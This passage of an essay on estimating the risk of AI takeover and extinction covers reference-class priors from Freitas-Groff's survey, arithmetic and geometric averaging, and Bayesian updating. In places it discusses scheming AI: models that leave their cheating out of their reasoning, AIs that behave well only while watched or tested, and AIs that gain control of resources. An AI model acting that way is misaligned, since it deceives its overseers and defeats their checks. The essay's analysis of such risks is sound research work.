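On the other hand, the link to human writing may weaken. Marks and colleagues explain the assistant as a character learned from text, but they leave open whether this account will still apply as later training grows and changes. There is no particular reason for training that rewards success to preserve a human character. If Byrnes is right that imitation can't take an AI far beyond human knowledge, a superintelligence would get most of its abilities from something else, and we could infer very little about it from the good behavior of chatbots.

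A sudden increase in ability would make prediction even harder. Carlsmith imagines copying a human brain into a computer and giving the copy an important job. We could get to know the copy first and test it in many situations. But we could rely on those tests much less if, on its first day in the job, we also gave it a drug that greatly increased its intelligence and altered its psychology. An AI that improved itself quickly might change in this way just as it gained the power to do serious harm.

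Good conduct in tests is also weaker evidence if the AI might be a schemer. Carlsmith thinks we should have begun to see more signs of scheming by now if AIs were secretly hostile. As of December 2025, he had not seen a model reason that it should take over the world because its values were alien to ours. This is mildly reassuring, but AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Researchers may therefore not learn a model's aims by reading its reasoning or asking it.

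How well today's models predict the first superintelligence's behavior depends on how it is built. If a company builds it in roughly the way companies build models now, today's models are probably a better guide than all the animals put together, and better than humans on most questions about conduct. If AIs redesign their successors over many generations, with less human text and more reward for success each time, today's models may be about as informative as a distant ancestor. Either way, the evidence has a gap, because people can still switch today's models off, and the models, like crows and octopuses, have never had the chance to take farmland, or anything else people need, in a way that people couldn't reverse.

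## Turning the evidence into a probability

Freitas-Groff's survey *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the fullest attempt to draw numerical estimates from known cases. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave it a $37,500 second prize in an AI essay contest. The survey covers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what we have called superintelligence. Freitas-Groff asked how likely such an AI is to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources now available to humans it would come to control.

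He collected figures for six reference classes and averaged them in two ways, with these results for the first fifty years.

| Class and what he counted | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Control, arithmetic mean | Control, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species: extinctions they caused, land and living matter they took | 6.69% | 0.52% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
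| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – | – |
| Past inventions that might have seemed dangerous or revolutionary | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| AI systems so far: accidents, and work they could automate | 0.07% | 0.14% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Products: serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.29% | 0.06% | – | – |
| Governments and companies: their share of wealth, spending and jobs | – | – | 20% | 29.4% |
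| Weighted average | 3.75% | 0.03% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

Freitas-Groff's overall prior runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI control of current human resources. He concludes that the risk is large enough to take seriously, though most of the classes give less than even odds of extinction. Control is broader than disaster, because an AI that ran every farm on its owners' orders would control a lot of resources without harming anyone.

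Some of the figures are much weaker than others. The one for AI systems so far rests on at most a few dozen incidents in which people died. Freitas-Groff fitted curves to the number of deaths and extended them to eight billion, but he reports that none passed a test of fit. He gives this class very little weight in estimating the probability of extinction, which seems right.

### Inventions that caused no extinction

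No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. But a rate of exactly zero would mean that no invention ever could. Freitas-Groff avoids this by starting from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is then

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

His fifty-year figures correspond to nine broad kinds of invention that might once have seemed able to wipe people out. With *n* = 9, the chance is 0.5/10, or 5%. When he counted such inventions individually, he found 81, which lowered the chance to 0.5/82, or 0.6%. Both calculations use the same history, so the eightfold difference comes from deciding what counts as one case. The choice of prior also matters, since Laplace's rule would give 9% and 1.2%.

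Freitas-Groff also calculated how dangerous inventions could be while still leaving a 1% chance that none of them caused extinction. For the nine kinds of invention, the limit is a 40% chance of extinction from each kind. For 81 inventions, it falls to 5.5% each. The record is also less reassuring than it looks because of observation selection, since nobody would be alive to study it if an invention had caused extinction.

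### How much depends on one class

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly dominant species and the next most to other threats. His averages for extinction fit relative weights of 15 for dominant species, 10 for other threats, 2 for products and 1 for AI systems so far. Past inventions seem to have no weight, and he says their figure should perhaps serve as an upper limit. With these weights, dominant species account for about 95% of the 3.75% average. Without them, the average would be 0.36%.

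The 6.69% for species depends in turn on a debatable choice to divide the human figure by a number of primate species. About half of all large land animal species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff points out that other apes and monkeys are also clever and, as far as he knows, have caused no extinctions. In some rows he therefore divides the 50% by the 8 great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and in others by the roughly 450 primate species, which gives 0.11%.

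Dividing by 450 makes sense if a superintelligence is as likely to resemble a randomly chosen primate as a human. But such an AI would be far cleverer than everything around it and able to remake the world, and humans are the only primates that have been anything like that. Replacing 6.69% with the undivided 50%, while keeping the other figures and weights, raises the overall average from 3.75% to about 27%. Freitas-Groff accepts that humans may be the most relevant case because they are the most intelligent.

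He also had to guess how fast an AI would act. He gives half the weight to the assumption that it changes the world as slowly as a new species does, so its human-like effects in the first fifty years are roughly zero. The other half goes to the assumption that its speed depends on how much computing it does, in which case the equivalent of everything humans have done to other species fits within those fifty years. This is why his 5.99% for resources is about half of the 12% he gives for the long run.

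Freitas-Groff's exchange with a reader about other human species shows that even a close comparison can give an uncertain estimate. He counted about 18 species in the human genus, of which perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*. He thought climate change was the best-supported explanation for most of the other extinctions, and he did not count a species as extinct if it had merged with ours by interbreeding. One in 18 is 5.6%, close to his average for species in general, but he left the figure out of the survey.

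Many of those 18 species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* existed, so it could not have wiped them out. If we count only the half-dozen or so that were still alive, one extinction gives a rate of about 17%. None of them survives as a separate species today, so the share that disappeared for any reason is 100%. Someone who wants to know whether humans would still exist alongside an AI might reasonably care most about the 100% figure, although it includes species that *Homo sapiens* may not have harmed.

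### Two ways of averaging

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by how many there are. Freitas-Groff calculates his geometric mean by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the odds from all *n* estimates together, taking the *n*th root, and turning the result back into a probability.

Suppose one estimate is 10% and another is 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/9 and 1/999, is about 1/95, which is a probability of about 1%. If the lower estimate falls to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, at 5.00%, but the probability from the geometric mean falls to 0.03%.

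The choice of average matters a great deal for dominant species, because Freitas-Groff's figures for their share of resources range from 50% down to less than one part in ten billion. The arithmetic mean of 5.99% is about 425 times the geometric mean of 0.0141%. For extinction across all the classes, the ratio is about 117.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each event should get 1/3, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, and the three add up to only about 97%. We could scale them up to 100%, but then our estimate for one event would depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

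The essay recommends averaging probabilities when one of several models is roughly right and we do not know which. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero, then the overall risk is 5%. The geometric mean would be zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing each zero with the smallest nonzero figure, but the result then depends on how small that figure is.

A commenter on the essay replied that the geometric method has consistently done better on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. That is good evidence for using it to combine different people's forecasts of the same event, since someone who gives an extreme answer may know something the others don't. But Freitas-Groff's lowest figures mostly come from assumptions such as dividing by 450, a number he didn't base on any special knowledge about AI. His rows are rival models, so the arithmetic mean suits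 them better. That mean depends mainly on a few high rows, which is worth mentioning when quoting it.

A different problem is that the geometric averages for control are inconsistent. Freitas-Groff gives 0.8% for the first ten years, 25.8% for the first fifty, and 3.3% in the long run. No class has a lower figure in the long run than after fifty years, so the fifty-year average can't exceed the long-run average if both use the same weights. If the 3.3% is right, the range for average control in his summary should run from at most 3.3% to 16%, instead of from 16% to 26%.

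### A worked example

A weighted average with fewer terms makes it easier to see which choices matter. The example here is the claim that a dominant AI gives real weight to human interests, meaning it would give up something it wanted in order to leave people what they need. All the numbers below are invented.

| Class | Probability | Starting weights | More weight on dominant species | More weight on clever humans |
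|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever humans | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dominant species | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AI systems so far | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Combined estimate** | | **0.44** | **0.32** | **0.56** |

With the starting weights, the estimate is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44.

Moving 0.2 of the weight from clever humans to dominant species lowers the estimate to 0.32, and moving it the other way raises the estimate to 0.56. So two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false. To settle the disagreement, they would have to discuss the weights, for instance by asking whether an AI would share whatever makes clever humans considerate.

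The method of averaging hardly matters here, since a geometric mean with the starting weights gives 0.40 and the arithmetic mean gives 0.44. But if the figure for dominant species were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the arithmetic mean would be 0.41 and the geometric mean about 0.08. Both averages are therefore worth asking for when someone's classes include very small probabilities.

### Updating on new evidence

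Suppose we then learn something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. We turn 0.44 into odds, which are 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. Doubling them gives 1.57, which corresponds to a probability of 1.57/2.57, or about 0.61. If we had started from 0.32 or 0.56, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 0.48 or 0.72, respectively.

We need to justify the "twice as likely" figure. Imagine a test in which an AI has a chance to take something people need and believes that nobody is watching. If 80% of AIs that care about human interests would pass, and 40% of those that don't care would pass, then a pass is twice as likely from an AI that cares, and the update is justified. But if the AI can tell that it is being tested, it will probably behave well even if it doesn't care. The two percentages are then almost equal, and our estimate should stay at about 0.44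 however well the AI behaves.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that nearly all the evidence about AI catastrophe is of this second kind. We would expect another year without a disaster whether AI is safe or a disaster is still to come. The post infers that even a thousand safe years would not bring the two sides to agree. This goes too far, because some pessimistic theories make predictions about the near future. Byrnes, for example, has said which training results would confuse him. But the argument holds for a schemer, which would leave the same record as a kind AI until it had an opportunity.

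The same post notes that people can interpret the same event in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while another may expect the shock to make governments act in time. A forecaster can guard against convenient interpretations by writing down both percentages before seeing the result.

Two other mistakes make updates too large. The first is using the same evidence twice. The 0.5 for AI systems so far already reflects how well today's chatbots behave, so we can't double the odds because a chatbot has behaved well again. The second is treating repeated results as independent. Three independent results, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability from 0.44 to 0.86. If the results come from three similar tests of one model, the second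 and third add little, and the probability should stay much closer to the 0.61 that one result would give.

### How wide the range should be

People who have thought about AI risk give very different probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an earlier survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a similar question with a median of about 50%. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already, and this audience answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI was much more capable.

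Long discussion doesn't seem to produce agreement either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

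It is hard to tell from past forecasts whom to trust. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the other score better. A good record on elections is therefore little help in judging whether someone's figure for AI should be 1% or one in a million.

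The essay concludes that such probabilities should not guide policy, and that animal extinctions are not evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. It is right about whether people will build one. Extinctions are more relevant to what a superintelligence would do once it was in control, although the match is poor. A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do, and if it does nothing, it is in effect treating the risk as small.

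A wide range of estimates can be enough for a decision. In the worked example, putting all the weight shared by the first two classes on just one of them gives estimates from 0.26 to 0.62. If the probabilities for all three classes could also be 0.1 too high or too low, the range becomes 0.16 to 0.72. The chance that the AI does not give real weight to human interests is then between 28% and 84%. A precaution worth taking at 28% is also worth taking at any higher chance. The range would matter much more for a policy that made sense only if the chance was above 50%.

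### Checks for someone else's prior

These checks work for optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alike.

- Has the forecaster split the trait? If the evidence is about one kind of conduct and the conclusion is about another, the prior has failed. An example is a forecast that an AI will be kind to humans, based on how well clever people cooperate with their equals.
- Would the forecaster have used the same class if it had given the opposite answer? Be suspicious if the forecast uses a single class, gives no reason for choosing it, and leaves out an obvious rival, such as dominant species in an optimist's forecast or considerate chatbots in a pessimist's.
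- Are the cases independent? A forecaster has probably got this wrong if their confidence depends on the number of people, species or chatbots, with no allowance for shared ancestry or training. Another bad sign is an estimate that changes a lot when someone splits one class into several.
- What would keep the trend going? A forecast fails here if it extends a line from known minds to a superintelligence but names no cause that would still operate in one. "Smarter people give more to charity" is a fact about people until somebody explains why an AI would do the same.
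- Is the range as wide as the evidence requires? It is too narrow if a reasonable change in the weights, or in the method of averaging, gives an answer outside it. Someone who reported the worked example as 44%, give or take two points, would fail this check, since moving a fifth of the weight changes the answer by twelve points.
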